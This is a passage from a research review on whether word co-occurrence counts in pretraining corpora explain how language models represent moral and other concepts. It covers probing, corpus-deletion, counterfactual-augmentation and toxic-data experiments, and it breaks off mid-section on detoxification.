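The last row probably matters most. An angle depends only on the two directions, whereas Yu and colleagues' distance depends on how well a direction sorts real posts. Labels on Reddit posts are noisy, and a post about a disloyal soldier could easily count as either loyalty or authority, which would shrink the distance. Noise widens angles instead, because random errors in two directions are nearly perpendicular in a space with 2,048 dimensions. Directions estimated from 32 pairs therefore look more distinct than the true directions are.

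The directions also depend on the comparison text. A direction that contrasts loyalty with authority cancels out anything the two share, but if each direction contrasts one foundation with neutral sentences, the shared part remains in both and raises their cosine. Running both comparisons on the same model and sentences would separate this effect from the others.

Reblitz-Richardson tested whether the foundations appear without human labels by having an algorithm group the vectors of moral sentences in OLMo-2 7B by similarity. On a scale where 1 means a perfect match with the six foundations and 0 means chance, the best result was 0.03. A probe can find a foundation when given labeled examples, but it could probably also learn to tell sentences about tennis from sentences about football. A model's vectors can therefore be used to distinguish the foundations, but there is little sign that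 the foundations are the main way the model organizes moral text.

### From descriptions of values to decisions

In *BACH-V*, Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2026) asked whether a model connects an abstract value with concrete events and choices. They studied ten values in six models, most of them assistants. The values include patriotism, equality and integrity, but also curiosity, satiety and rest.

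For each value, GPT-4o wrote 400 sentences about it and 400 unrelated ones. Language models then explained these sentences in short passages. GPT-4o rated every word in the passages from 0 to 6 for its relevance to the value, and a linear probe learned to predict the ratings from a model's vectors. In most models, the probes worked best in the middle layers.

Zhang and colleagues then applied the probes to stories about events and to the reasoning behind decisions. A story might illustrate curiosity without mentioning it, by describing children who spend hours deciphering a diary from the attic. In all six models, the probe for a value scored higher on text about that value than on text about the others. Ratings of the stories by GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 largely agreed with the probes. These results support the idea that a model represents descriptions and examples of a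 value in related ways, although most of the training text and labels came from another language model.

Steering along the same directions changed how relevant the models judged an event to be to a value and which of two actions they chose, but not their judgments of abstract passages. Zhang and colleagues suggest that abstract values act as stable anchors, but the comparison was uneven. They recognize that near-certainty resists steering, and they had removed the events and decisions about which the model was nearly certain. The models were already almost certain whether an abstract passage was relevant, so steering had little room to change those judgments. A fair comparison would use abstract passages about which the model was as unsure as it was about the events and decisions.

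The method in *BACH-V* also works for satiety and rest, which are hardly moral values, so its results are evidence about how models represent abstract concepts in general. *BACH-V* also does not rule out a simple explanation based on shared vocabulary. GPT-4o had to name the value in each relevant sentence, so the probes may have learned which words tend to accompany "curiosity". A story about a diary could then score highly because "discovered" and "hidden" appear in similar contexts, which is second-order association. Training a probe on word2vec vectors and testing it on the same stories would show how much of the transfer requires a language model.

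## Corpus counts compared with the inside of language models

To test whether word counts predict what is inside a language model, researchers have to measure both a corpus and a model and compare the results. They have done this with facts about countries and musicians, with months, years and US states, and with families of nouns. One search of recent preprints found no similar study of moral words, but it could easily have missed one.

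### Pairs of facts in two trillion tokens

When a language model reads "Miles Davis plays the", it computes a vector for "Miles Davis" and, many layers later, a vector at the end of the phrase, which it uses to predict "trumpet". For some kinds of fact, such as which instrument a musician plays, one simple formula can replace the computation between those two vectors, and it also works for "Cat Stevens" and "guitar". For other kinds, no such formula works well. In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) asked whether corpus counts explain the difference.

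The formula is linear:

o ≈ W × s + b

Here, s is the subject's vector at a middle layer and o is the final vector at the end of the phrase. To estimate the matrix W, Merullo and colleagues measured how small changes in s alter o for eight examples of a relation, averaged the results and rescaled them. They then used the formula to edit the vector for "Miles Davis" so that the model would predict "guitar". They use the term "causality" for the share of such edits that succeed, and they regard a relation scoring above 0.9 as nearly perfectly linear.

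They started with 25 factual relations, such as a country and its largest city or a person and their mother, which involve 10,488 different subjects and objects. They dropped the relation between landmarks and continents because the answer was Antarctica 74% of the time.

Merullo and colleagues used two OLMo models for the counts, with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. The models' training corpus, Dolma, is public, and Ai2 also publishes enough information to rebuild the training batches in their original order. The researchers searched about two trillion tokens and counted how often a subject and its object appeared in the same training sequence, which took about a day on 900 processors. They couldn't rebuild the batches for GPT-J, an older open model, so they counted pairs within whole documents of its corpus, the Pile. The two ways of counting gave very similar results for OLMo.

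Causality had a correlation of 0.82 with the average number of times that a relation's subjects and objects appeared together, compared with 0.66 for the frequency of the subjects and 0.59 for the frequency of the objects. How often the two terms appeared together in the training data therefore seems to matter most. Relations were usually nearly linear once their pairs had appeared together about 1,000 times on average for OLMo-7B, 2,000 times for GPT-J and 4,000 times for OLMo-1B. It didn't matter when in training the model reached that number.

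A model can answer correctly without storing the fact in this form. A star and its constellation appeared together in the corpus only about 21 times on average. OLMo-7B named the right constellation 84% of the time when the prompt included five examples, but only 44% of the edits worked.

These are correlations from three models, and frequent relations may differ from rare ones in other ways. Nobody changed the counts to see whether the formula would stop working. The thresholds also use raw counts, which would mean little for common moral words. In a corpus of a billion sequences, two unrelated words that each appear in one sequence in a thousand would appear together in about 1,000 sequences by chance.

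Merullo and colleagues left non-factual associations for later work because they are harder to count. Models associate pilots with men, but "pilot" doesn't lead to "man" the way "France" leads to "Paris". Most moral associations are like the one between pilots and men. "Theft" goes with "wrong", but also with "police", "identity" and "car", and none of these is the correct answer to a question about theft. They also predict whether a linear formula exists, but not how far apart "theft" and "cruelty" should be.

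### From the model back to the corpus

Merullo and colleagues also tried to use the model alone to estimate how often a term appeared in a corpus. They trained a statistical model on OLMo-7B, using how well the linear formula worked and the probability OLMo-7B assigned to the correct answer. They then applied it to GPT-J without using any counts from GPT-J's corpus.

Its estimates of how often an object appeared were within a factor of ten of the truth 65% of the time, compared with 42% using answer probabilities alone and 31% when always guessing the average. Some estimates were very good, such as 2,986,989 occurrences for "Australia", which actually appeared 3,582,602 times. Others were far off. The method predicted 974,550 occurrences for the constellation Boötes, which appeared 2,817 times. For Princess Diana, who appeared 27,094 times, it predicted 5,826 when the subject was Prince William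 and 131 when it was Prince Harry.

Moral geometry depends on how often two words appear together, and the method was much worse at estimating that. On relations held out from OLMo-7B, its estimates for pairs were slightly better than guessing the average and were typically wrong by a factor of about seven. In the four-word example with "kind" and "cruel", the whole good–bad axis came from the difference between words appearing together at 3 times the chance rate and at 1.5 times. A sevenfold error would hide that twofold difference, so the method can't yet reveal the moral associations in a secret corpus.

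### Months, years and states

Karkada and colleagues (2026) predict how words are arranged, rather than that a formula exists. They computed the table M from 3.37 million English Wikipedia articles containing 2.72 billion words. They measured how M falls as two months or two years get further apart, fitted an exponential curve to the decline, and used their theorems to draw the shape the vectors should form.

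Karkada and colleagues compared these shapes with vectors from Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. They gave it prompts such as "The month of the year is January" and "In the year 1776" and recorded the vector at the last token. The months formed a circle in the right order, and the years from 1700 to 2020 formed a curved line, as predicted. They call the agreement excellent, but they show it in plots and pictures of Gram matrices and don't give a single measure of fit, so it is hard to say how much of the model's geometry the prediction explains.

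Some of that geometry has causes other than corpus counts. Gemma splits years into single digits, so it gives similar vectors to 1735, 1835 and 1935, a similarity that counts of whole words would not predict. For US states, the strongest pattern in Gemma separated two-token names, such as "West Virginia", from the rest. Karkada and colleagues left that pattern out and found that the next strongest patterns varied smoothly across the map.

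The prediction for the states assumed that M falls exponentially with the distance between two states on a map, with constants that Karkada and colleagues chose by eye. It didn't come from counts. Word embeddings from the Wikipedia counts showed similar patterns, as did EmbeddingGemma, a model that turns texts into vectors. The comparison therefore links counts to the language model through the geographic pattern they share.

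More broadly, Gemma's correct ordering of the months can't show whether corpus counts are responsible, because any system that had learned the calendar might arrange them the same way. Twelve months can go round a circle in about 20 million different orders, so Gemma can't have found the right one by luck. The best evidence would come from cases where the predictions from counts and from the calendar differ. For example, the calendar couldn't explain a language model having the same kinks at the world wars as the Wikipedia embeddings.

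Moral words have no agreed order, so a prediction about them is harder to check against common sense but more informative if it succeeds. Two studies of trained models found that fairness lies closer to authority than to care, the opposite of what Moral Foundations Theory predicts. A table of counts might predict the same arrangement the studies found, in which case the counts and the theory would make different predictions.

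Gemma's training corpus also differs from Wikipedia. The agreement suggests that months and years have similar statistics in most English text. Moral language probably varies more, since an encyclopedia, a forum and a collection of sermons treat disobedience very differently, so a test of moral concepts should use the model's own training corpus.

### Families of nouns

Nava and Wyart measured the fit on small trees from WordNet, each with 15 nouns in four levels. They predicted a Gram matrix from the average rate at which M falls with distance in the tree, then compared it with the Gram matrices of word2vec vectors and of vectors from Gemma 2B, an earlier Google model.

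Their measure, called eigenspace alignment, takes the k strongest patterns in each matrix and asks how far the two sets overlap:

g(k) = (1/k) × (sum of the squared inner products between the two sets of patterns)

With k = 2, the score is 1 if both of the model's patterns lie in the plane that the theory predicts. It is 0.5 if one lies in that plane and the other is perpendicular to it. For random patterns over 15 words, the average is 2/15, or about 0.13. Nava and Wyart compare sets of patterns because the theory predicts that some patterns are exactly equal in strength, such as the split between birds and fish and the split between flowers and trees. A real model may show any mixture of those two.

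To summarize a tree in one number, they subtracted k/15, the score expected by chance, from g(k) and added up the differences from k = 1 to 15. They tested up to 5,000 trees for each starting word. For many starting words, including "organism" and "cognition", the vectors from both word2vec and Gemma scored well above the same vectors with shuffled labels.

The Gemma vectors in this test are unembeddings. A model has one unembedding for each token in its vocabulary, and it predicts the next token by comparing its final internal vector with each of them. Unembeddings don't change with context, so they are the part of a language model most like word2vec. Their agreement with a theory of word2vec is therefore less surprising than agreement in the middle layers would be.

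The shuffled labels are also an easy baseline to beat. Beating them shows that the vectors reflect the tree, but WordNet's editors built the tree from word meanings. As with the calendar, a model that had learned those meanings in some other way could pass the test. The predicted matrix uses an average over many word pairs, so the test doesn't check whether a pair with an unusually high count is also unusually close in Gemma.

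Park and colleagues found that the difference between the vectors for "bird" and "animal" is nearly perpendicular to the vector for "animal". They explained this by its usefulness, since a model could then change the kind of animal without changing whether it is an animal. Nava and Wyart weaken this rival explanation, because they found nearly the same right angles in vectors built from their fitted curve alone. So if "cruelty" minus "vice" turned out to be perpendicular to "vice" in some model, that wouldn't show that the model had a special mechanism for moral categories.

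### What context adds

In Gemma, the vector for "May" moves towards its place among the months only when the prompt makes clear that the word means the month. When Karkada and colleagues gave the model the month names alone, "May" stayed out of place in every layer, so the move must depend on the words before it.

A table of pair counts can't adjust a word's position to its context. It would place "just", for example, according to an average of its uses, most of which mean "only" or "recently". A language model can move its representation of "just" towards "honest" in the phrase "a just ruler", and the prediction from counts would miss that shift.

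Context also changes the vectors of unambiguous words. In *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, Hu, Niu and Varma (2026) gave models a neutral prompt, "Thinking of the following concept", and then prompts about a word's category, appearance, typical situations, emotional associations or place in general knowledge. They measured how far and in what direction the word's vector moved. No single direction accounted for more than 15% of the variation across about 1,000 words. The vectors of abstract words moved in more varied directions than those of concrete words, with correlations between concreteness and variety of −0.21 to −0.41 in four models. Moral words are mostly abstract, so a single vector may describe them less well than it describes concrete words such as "hammer".

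Hu and colleagues also found that language models resemble one another more than they resemble word2vec or GloVe, and that the gap grows in later layers. They conclude that co-occurrence statistics can't account for what the models share. The result doesn't quite establish this, because the word2vec and GloVe vectors were trained on different corpora and with different methods. Vectors computed from a model's own corpus might resemble the model more closely. But one would expect the gap to widen if early layers encode something like word counts and later layers add information from context.

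Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026), in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, examined how that happens. A language model brings in context through attention heads. At each word, a head gives weights to that word and the earlier ones, then adds a weighted sum of vectors computed from them. Adler and colleagues replaced these changing weights with averages over a corpus, which they call a mean field:

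addition to word s = sum over words t of P(s, t) × v(t)

P(s, t) is the average attention from s to t, and v(t) is what the head computes from the average vector of t. Starting from the model's input vectors, they applied this formula layer by layer to predict each word's average vector. They then repeated the prediction with weights based on how often two words occur within five words of each other. The table gives the average cosine between predicted and real vectors over all layers, after subtracting the overall average.

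| Source of the attention weights | GPT-2 | Gemma-2 2B |
|---|---|---|
| Measured average attention | 0.907 | 0.830 |
| Co-occurrence counts | 0.834 | 0.724 |
| No other words in the context | 0.797 | 0.686 |

Adler and colleagues observe that simple co-occurrence reproduces much of the effect of average attention. But a baseline with no other words in the context already achieves most of that accuracy. Measured attention improves on this baseline by 0.110 in GPT-2. Co-occurrence counts achieve about a third of the improvement from measured attention in GPT-2 and about a quarter in Gemma-2. Numerical problems spoiled the comparison in a third model, Qwen-3-14B. The count-based version also uses the model's own weights for everything except the distribution of attention, so it isn't a prediction from the corpus alone.

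The study covered the 1,000 most frequent tokens, which probably include "good" and "right" but not "cruel". It also predicted a word's average vector, but moral judgment often depends on how a particular sentence differs from the average.

### When order starts to matter

Adler and colleagues used a related method to find when in training a model begins to depend on more than which words came earlier. In Pythia, a family of open models with copies saved throughout training, they replaced the output of every attention head with an estimate that ignores the order of the earlier words. They did this at the 1,000 most frequent tokens, which make up 65% of the text.

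For roughly the first 100 training steps, the replacement made almost no difference to Pythia's predictions, even though the predictions were improving quickly. From about step 128, it made them increasingly worse. This happened at the same step in models with 160 million, 1.4 billion and 12 billion parameters. By then, Pythia had read about 270 million tokens, less than 0.1% of its training text. At the end of training, the larger models predicted text better than the smaller ones, but they were all about equally good without word order and other details of context.

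The stage at which a language model works like a bag of words is therefore very short. Adler and colleagues found signs that it ends at roughly the same point in OLMo-2 as in Pythia, though few early OLMo-2 checkpoints exist. Moral geometry seems to take longer to form, since the moral directions that Reblitz-Richardson measured in OLMo-2 1B kept growing more alike until about step 5,000. If the bag-of-words stage ends that early in OLMo-2, much of the common component of these directions formed when the model was already using more than the set of words in its context. That component may still reflect pair counts, but the timing doesn't prove that it does.

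A long context, such as a thousand-word passage about theft, probably appears only once in a corpus, so training provides only one example of the word that follows it. Two such passages may be followed by different words, so it isn't obvious why their vectors should end up close together. Neural collapse, a well-supported theory of classifiers, predicts that training will eventually make the vectors for different answers equally far apart, whatever the inputs mean.

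Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis (2026) studied this with small artificial languages in *Structure Before Collapse*. In the simplest language, each input had an identity number, a shade and a shape. If the shade was "dark red" and the shape was "small circle", the model had to answer "red circle". There were 800 inputs and eight possible answers, which the model had to treat as separate labels. Zhao and colleagues correlated the Gram matrix of the model's vectors with a table of how many attributes each pair of inputs shared.

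Early in training, the correlation came close to 1 in some models. The vectors for inputs about red circles and red squares were close together, although these inputs never had the same answer. With further training, this structure faded and the vectors moved towards equal spacing. The correlation also rose early in training for two more complicated languages, including one in which a sentence's tree structure determined which earlier word limited the answer.

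This shows that meaningful geometry can form without shared next words, but it isn't evidence against word counts, because "dark red" appears with every red answer and pair counts therefore still contain the pattern. Zhao and colleagues reproduced the rise and fall for the simplest language with a model that adds up word vectors regardless of order. The tree language is harder to explain with counts, because the same word limits the answer in one position and has no effect in another. The later fading may not occur in ordinary language models, which read most of their text only once, whereas these small models saw the same examples up to 10,000 times.

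### Negation, quotation and order

Pair counts miss some distinctions that matter particularly for morality. "It is wrong to lie, not to help" and "It is wrong to help, not to lie" contain the same words, so a simple count of the pairs within each sentence gives the same result. Karkada and colleagues' counts would differ slightly, because they give closer pairs more weight. In their 16-word window, a pair d words apart adds 17 − d to the count. The first sentence therefore adds 15 for "wrong" and "lie" and 12 for "wrong" and "help", and the second swaps these values.

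Weighting by distance doesn't capture simple negation. "Lying is always wrong" and "Lying is not wrong" both add 14 to the count for "lying" with "wrong". The sentences differ only in the counts for "always" and "not", which appear with almost every other word.

Quotation causes a similar problem. If a tyrant in a novel declares that mercy is weakness, the sentence adds as much to the count for "mercy" and "weakness" as the same sentence in an essay that argues for the idea. Second-order association might recover a little of the difference, since the novel also puts both words near "tyrant". But the table doesn't record who is speaking or whether the author agrees.

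These gaps probably make the counts a worse guide to whether a text presents something as right or wrong than to which topics are moral. The counts remain a reasonable guide to moral topics because a sentence denying that gambling is wrong is still about the morality of gambling. Denials also distort the counts little when nearly everyone agrees, as with murder. On a disputed subject such as civil disobedience, however, one corpus might mostly affirm that it is wrong and another mostly deny it. If the words appeared together equally often and had similar neighbours, M would be almost the same for both corpora, but models trained on them might well produce different judgements of civil disobedience.

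Language models can use word order, but the errors that Hämmerl and colleagues found with negation show that not every measure of their moral representations reflects it. A useful test would score "Lying is wrong", "Lying is not wrong" and "Lying is acceptable" along a moral direction at every layer. If the first two scored alike in early layers but differently in later ones, the layer where their scores first differed would show where the model goes beyond pair counts. Adding "The tyrant said that" to the start of each sentence would similarly test where the model takes the speaker into account.

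### A direct test for moral words

The methods for a direct comparison already exist. A researcher would start with a model whose training text is public, such as OLMo, and choose perhaps 60 moral words before looking at any results. The list should include positive and negative words for every moral foundation, and each word should have one main sense. "Cruel", "generous" and "treason" would work, but "right" and "just" have several senses and belong in a separate test of context. Each word should also be a single token if possible, given what happened with "West Virginia".

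The next step is to compute M from the model's own corpus. The counts have to cover more than the 60 chosen words, because the vectors depend on patterns across the whole vocabulary and M has many negative eigenvalues, which change the predicted geometry. When studying months and years, Karkada and colleagues avoided this calculation by fitting a curve to part of the table, which they say is why they usually failed to predict the absolute size of the patterns. Moral words have no obvious curve to fit, so the test needs the full table, for example for the 25,000 most frequent words plus any moral words not among them. Dolma has roughly 700 times as much text as the Wikipedia corpus, which should give usable counts even for fairly rare words.

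The researcher would keep the strongest few hundred modes from the table, compute a vector for each of the 60 moral words, subtract the average vector from each, and calculate the Gram matrix of the results. The researcher should fix the number of modes in advance, because trying many values and reporting the best one would exaggerate the fit.

The researcher would then put the same 60 words into several prompts, record the model's vector for each word at every layer, and compute a Gram matrix for each layer. A prompt such as "The moral quality of the act was" would bring out the moral sense of each word, but it might also make the contrast between good and bad stronger than it is in other contexts, so the researcher should also include neutral prompts for comparison.

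Sixty words form 1,770 pairs. The simplest measure of fit is the correlation between the two matrices over these pairs, which is close to what Zhao and colleagues used. Nava and Wyart's alignment score would show whether the strongest patterns agree. The pairs aren't independent, since each word appears in 59 of them, so the researcher should shuffle the words in one matrix thousands of times and count how often the shuffled matrix fits as well as the original. Comparing the model's matrices from two sets of prompts would show how consistent the model is, and a prediction can't be expected to match the model much better than those two matrices match each other.

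Even if the counts fit well, they might do so only because they reflect something simpler. The researcher should therefore also make rival predictions from other information about the same words.

| Rival prediction | What makes two words similar |
|---|---|
| Valence | People rate them as equally pleasant or unpleasant |
| Frequency | They are equally common in the corpus |
| Dictionary similarity | They have similar definitions or are close in WordNet |
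| Another corpus | Their counts in Wikipedia are similar |

Suppose that the counts have a correlation of 0.6 with the model's geometry, valence has a correlation of 0.5 with it, and the two predictions have a correlation of 0.7 with each other. The correlation between counts and the model with valence held constant, known as a partial correlation, is then

(0.6 − 0.5 × 0.7) / √[(1 − 0.5²) × (1 − 0.7²)] ≈ 0.40

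In this invented case, counts would predict something beyond pleasantness. Both figures are worth reporting. The 0.6 measures how well counts predict the geometry, including any part that concerns pleasantness. The 0.40 is better evidence that counts predict something specific to moral words.

Dictionary similarity is the hardest alternative explanation to rule out. If it matched the model as well as the counts did, then, as with the circle of months, we would know that the model arranges words by meaning but not how it learned to do so. The most convincing result would be a set of words that are close in the model and, for some accidental reason, in the corpus, but not in the dictionary. A comparison with Wikipedia would then show whether the accidental closeness was specific to that corpus.

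Hu and colleagues' findings suggest that the fit will get worse in later layers, as context moves each word away from its average position. For ambiguous words such as "just", the fit could improve if the researcher counted only their moral uses in the corpus, because a suitable prompt would move the model's vector towards the intended sense, as it did with "May".

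## Experiments that change the corpus and measure the representation

Even if word counts closely matched a model's moral geometry, we wouldn't know that the counts had caused it. A corpus in which "cruel" and "brutal" have similar neighbours probably also contains similar arguments about cruelty and brutality, and either could be why the model represents the two words similarly. To find out which, a researcher has to change one feature of the text and leave everything else the same.

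Yu and colleagues attribute the moral geometry they found to pretraining, and Reblitz-Richardson attributes it to corpus statistics, but neither study altered a corpus. Merullo and colleagues suggest adjusting training data so that terms reach chosen frequencies, which would test whether frequency causes the linear structure they observed.

Comparing existing models trained on different corpora takes less compute than training new ones, but it is less informative. In *Pythia*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) point out that two corpora differ in many ways at once, and that even the order of the training data may affect a model's biases. Training also starts from random numbers, set by a value called the seed, so two runs on the same corpus with different seeds produce different models. If a change to the corpus raises a probe's accuracy by one percentage point, we need to know whether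 a new seed alone could have done the same.

The drawback is that every version of the corpus needs its own training run. This is practical for word embeddings. Chiang, Camacho-Collados and Pardos (2020), in *Understanding the Source of Semantic Regularities in Word Embeddings*, trained 184 of them in about 1,980 hours on a single 48-core machine, or about 11 hours each. Language models take much more computation. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, needed up to 12 hours on 16 Nvidia H100 processors to train each one-billion-parameter model, although they used less than a tenth of the text that the Pythia models were trained on.

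### Deleting the sentences that link two words

Chiang and colleagues asked whether words such as "Lisbon" and "Portugal" have to appear in the same sentence for an embedding to capture the relation between them. They started with about 106 million sentences of web text. For each of 26 relations, they deleted every sentence that contained both words of a known pair, trained word2vec on the rest, and tested the resulting embeddings with analogies such as "Paris is to France as Berlin is to what?"

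Deleting sentences also makes the words rarer, so in a second version Chiang and colleagues replaced each deleted sentence with two new ones, each containing one of the two words. They also tried a broader deletion, which removed every sentence containing any two words from the relation's list, so that "Lisbon" could not appear even with "Spain" in the same sentence. The table gives the percentage of analogies that the embeddings completed correctly.

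| Relation | Original corpus | Pairs deleted | Pairs replaced | Harsher deletion | Harsher, replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World capitals | 49.4 | 31.3 | 32.7 | 30.1 | 33.6 |
| Family (king, queen) | 91.1 | 85.0 | 82.0 | 69.8 | 72.9 |
| Opposites with degrees (aware, unaware) | 21.3 | 20.0 | 19.8 | 17.1 | 22.1 |
| Either-or opposites (before, after) | 27.6 | 26.2 | 27.6 | 28.6 | 35.1 |
| Average of 6 relations, Google test | 51.9 | 43.7 | 43.9 | 41.2 | 42.7 |
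| Average of 20 relations, BATS test | 18.3 | 16.2 | 16.4 | 13.3 | 16.0 |

The embedding kept most of its accuracy. Accuracy on world capitals fell sharply, but some wrong answers were close. For the capital of Spain, the embedding ranked Barcelona and Valencia first and second, and Madrid fifth. It still associated Spanish cities with Spain, but no longer identified the capital among them.

The two rows of opposites are the closest here to "honest" and "dishonest". Deleting the sentences that contained both opposites barely changed their scores, and one of the harsher versions improved the score for either-or opposites. However, most of these analogies failed with the original corpus too, so the test could easily have missed some damage. Chiang and colleagues trained only 184 embeddings on 156 altered corpora and the originals, so most corpora can have had only one training run, and differences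 of a point or two may be noise.

### The words that carried the relation

Chiang and colleagues think an embedding learns features of each word separately. Even if the corpus had no sentences about both Madrid and Spain, "Madrid" would still appear in text about government buildings, city life and Europe. This is their interpretation, and they did not test which words were responsible.

Karkada and colleagues tested this on the names of the months. They edited the table of counts instead of deleting sentences. For every pair of months, they set the co-occurrence rate to what chance would give, which turned the 144 month–month entries of M into zeros and left the other 625 million or so unchanged. They then computed vectors of 1,000 numbers for all 25,000 words. The months still formed a circle in the right order ("May" was again left out), and their Gram matrix closely matched the month–month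 entries from before the edit.

Editing the table is more precise than deleting sentences, because deleting a sentence removes its other words too. The calculation also involves no random seed. But it uses altered counts, so it doesn't show that a language model would recover the circle from altered text.

To find out where the circle came from, Karkada and colleagues shrank the vocabulary to the 12 months and a few helper words, and again set the values for every pair of months to zero. The months returned to their correct order with ten highly seasonal helpers, but not with the number words from "one" to "seventeen", which have no season. The reconstruction improved as they added more seasonal words, and more slowly when they added words picked at random.

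They had chosen the seasonal words with a score that uses calendar order, so it isn't surprising that these words helped. The full-vocabulary calculation avoids this problem because it involved no selection.

Helper words could do the same for moral vocabulary. Take "kind", "honest", "cruel" and "corrupt" again, and set all the entries of M among them to zero. Then add two helpers, "admire" and "condemn", with these invented values:

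| | admire | condemn |
|---|---|---|
| kind, honest | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| cruel, corrupt | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| admire | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| condemn | 0.4 | 1.0 |

The second-strongest mode of this six-word table has an eigenvalue of 1.2. "Kind" and "honest" each score +0.29 on it, and "cruel" and "corrupt" each score −0.29, so the good–bad axis is present again. In an embedding that keeps the two strongest modes, the inner product of "kind" and "honest" is 0.26 and that of "kind" and "cruel" is 0.06, although the table's entries for both pairs are zero.

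### Would deleting moral statements work?

If a developer removed every sentence that describes theft as wrong, bad or immoral, "theft" would still appear near "victim", "guilty" and "ashamed", as "fraud" and "assault" do. The deletion experiments suggest that an embedding trained on the remaining text would still group theft with other wrongs.

They don't prove it, because moral helper words may be less reliable than seasonal ones. "Ski" suggests winter in almost any text, but "prison" appears both in stories about thieves and in stories about dissidents the writer admires. So the remaining words might not show which side the writer takes, especially on a disputed subject such as civil disobedience.

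The deletion experiment on pleasantness by Wang and colleagues is also less reassuring, since most of their scores changed significantly even though flowers still scored as more pleasant than insects. A deletion may thus preserve a broad contrast while changing the scores of particular groups, much as Spanish cities stayed near Spain while Madrid was no longer represented as the capital.

Both deletion experiments used word embeddings, so their results may not hold for language models. Like a word embedding, a language model has far fewer dimensions than words, so it can't store every word pair separately. But it can learn from whole sentences, so a few clear statements might affect it more than their share of the counts would suggest.

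### Swapping words

Substitution changes which words appear together while leaving the rest of each sentence intact. The best-known method is counterfactual data augmentation, which dates from 2018. For each sentence with a gendered word, it adds a copy with the gender reversed, so a corpus containing "she is a nurse" also gets "he is a nurse". If "nurse" appears 370 times near "she" and 100 times near "he", it appears 470 times near each after augmentation. The ratio drops from 3.7 to 1, and its natural logarithm from 1.31 to 0.

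Biderman and colleagues retrained four Pythia models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, from copies saved during training. They repeated the last 7% of training (21 billion tokens) on the same text in the same order, but changed masculine pronouns to feminine ones and left feminine pronouns unchanged. For the 1.4-billion-parameter model, they also repeated the last 21% (63 billion tokens). They then compared each retrained model with the original.

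Biderman and colleagues used WinoBias to measure how often a model prefers the stereotypical pronoun for an occupation. This preference weakened at every model size and reversed in the largest model. Bias also fell at every size on CrowS-Pairs, which compares the probabilities of more and less stereotypical sentences, but the scores fluctuated so much during training that they question the test's reliability. The models' general language ability barely declined.

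This shows that word frequencies late in training can change a model's behavior. It is weaker evidence about associations between gender and occupation, because the swap also made "she" far more common than "he". A model that had only become more likely to predict "she" everywhere would look less stereotyped on sentences about mechanics and more stereotyped on sentences about nurses. Measuring the occupation vectors would help separate the two effects, but the study measured only behavior.

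In *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs*, Trhlik, Caines and Buttery (2026) later added the controls that this kind of experiment needs. They trained small BERT-like models from scratch on a 100-million-word corpus, which took about 30 processor-hours per model, compared with more than 500 for BERT. Adding gender-swapped sentences enlarged the corpus by about 59%, so they trained another model on a corpus enlarged by duplicating the same number of randomly chosen sentences. Bias fell clearly with the swapped sentences and only slightly with the duplicates. Repeating the swap with four different seeds gave similar results.

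Trhlik and colleagues also deleted all toxic or hateful sentences, which made up 3.39% of the corpus. This reduced bias more than deleting an equal number of harmless sentences. Like Biderman and colleagues, they measured bias with CrowS-Pairs and a similar test, and did not probe the models' vectors for gender.

Swapping moral words produces less natural sentences than swapping gendered pronouns. "He" and "she" are interchangeable in most sentences, but few people would change "the court jailed him for his cruelty" to "the court jailed him for his kindness". If a researcher added a swapped copy of every sentence containing either word, "cruelty" and "kindness" would have identical contexts, and no method that learns from this text could tell them apart. This would not show that word counts shape moral geometry, because the swap equalizes whole sentences as well as the counts of word pairs.

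### Adding toxic text

Li and colleagues changed a language model's pretraining corpus and then examined the model's internal representations. Developers commonly filter toxic text out of pretraining data. Li and colleagues suspected that this filtering leaves a model with a poor representation of toxicity, which makes toxic output harder to suppress.

They reason that a model has to represent more features than it has dimensions, so some features' directions must overlap. They define the entanglement of a feature as the largest absolute cosine between its direction and any other feature's direction. If the toxicity direction has cosines of 0.1, 0.3 and −0.6 with three other directions, its entanglement is 0.6. Pushing the model's vectors one unit along the toxicity direction would also move them −0.6 units along the third.

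Li and colleagues first tested this on a tiny transformer (the type of network behind most language models) whose vectors had only four numbers. It learned 12 distinct sequences generated by three artificial sources. For 12 directions in four dimensions, the largest overlap can't be below √[(12 − 4) / (11 × 4)], or 0.43. The average entanglement of the well-represented sequences was about 0.8. They then made one source rarer than the others and trained ten models with different seeds on each mixture. When that source was rarest, its sequences were more entangled than the rest, and their entanglement fell towards the average as their share of the data grew.

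For the main experiment, they trained OLMo-1B models on mixtures of C4, a large collection of web text filtered for quality and toxicity, and 4chan, an anonymous forum notorious for abuse. They kept the amount of C4 text constant and raised the share of 4chan text from 0% to 25% in steps of five percentage points. They trained on each of the six mixtures with two seeds, for 12 runs in total.

Li and colleagues measured the representation using 8,960 short texts about minority groups from the ToxiGen dataset, which people had rated for toxicity. They trained a linear probe on the output of each of OLMo-1B's 384 attention heads at the last token, and compared the model trained without 4chan text with the one trained on 25% 4chan text. Average accuracy was higher in the model trained with 4chan text, with a 95% confidence interval for the difference of 0.67 to 1.18 (presumably percentage points).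 The average gain was small, but the number of heads with especially accurate probes also increased.

The evidence is weaker than the interval suggests. The statistical test treats the heads as its sample, but all the heads in a model come from the same training run. Li and colleagues compared one model of each kind, so we can't tell how much the average would differ between two seeds. They also reported probe results only for the two ends of the range, so we don't know whether separability rises steadily with the share of toxic text.

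Li and colleagues' abstract describes the representation of toxicity in OLMo as less entangled, but they calculated entanglement only for the tiny model. For OLMo, they measured how accurately probes could detect toxicity. A probe can be accurate even if its direction overlaps with others, so the claim about OLMo is an inference.

They also listed the 50 tokens closest to the toxicity direction in each model. About 6 were toxic in the model trained without 4chan text, and 11 in the model trained with it. The second list includes "stupid", "worst" and "mock", but also "Jew" and "Jews", which name a group of people and aren't insults. Co-occurrence could explain this, because abuse on a forum often appears beside the name of its target. The list for the model trained without 4chan text includes "Gay", so filtering hadn't removed the problem. In both models, the direction seems to mix hostility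 with its usual targets, which is a reason for caution about any moral direction from a similar probe.

### Easier to detoxify

Adding 4chan text made the untreated models more toxic, at least up to a share of 20%. This fits *Detoxification for LLM* (2026), which reports that rewriting toxic text before training substantially lowers a model's toxicity. Li and colleagues got a surprising result when they tried to suppress the toxicity afterwards.

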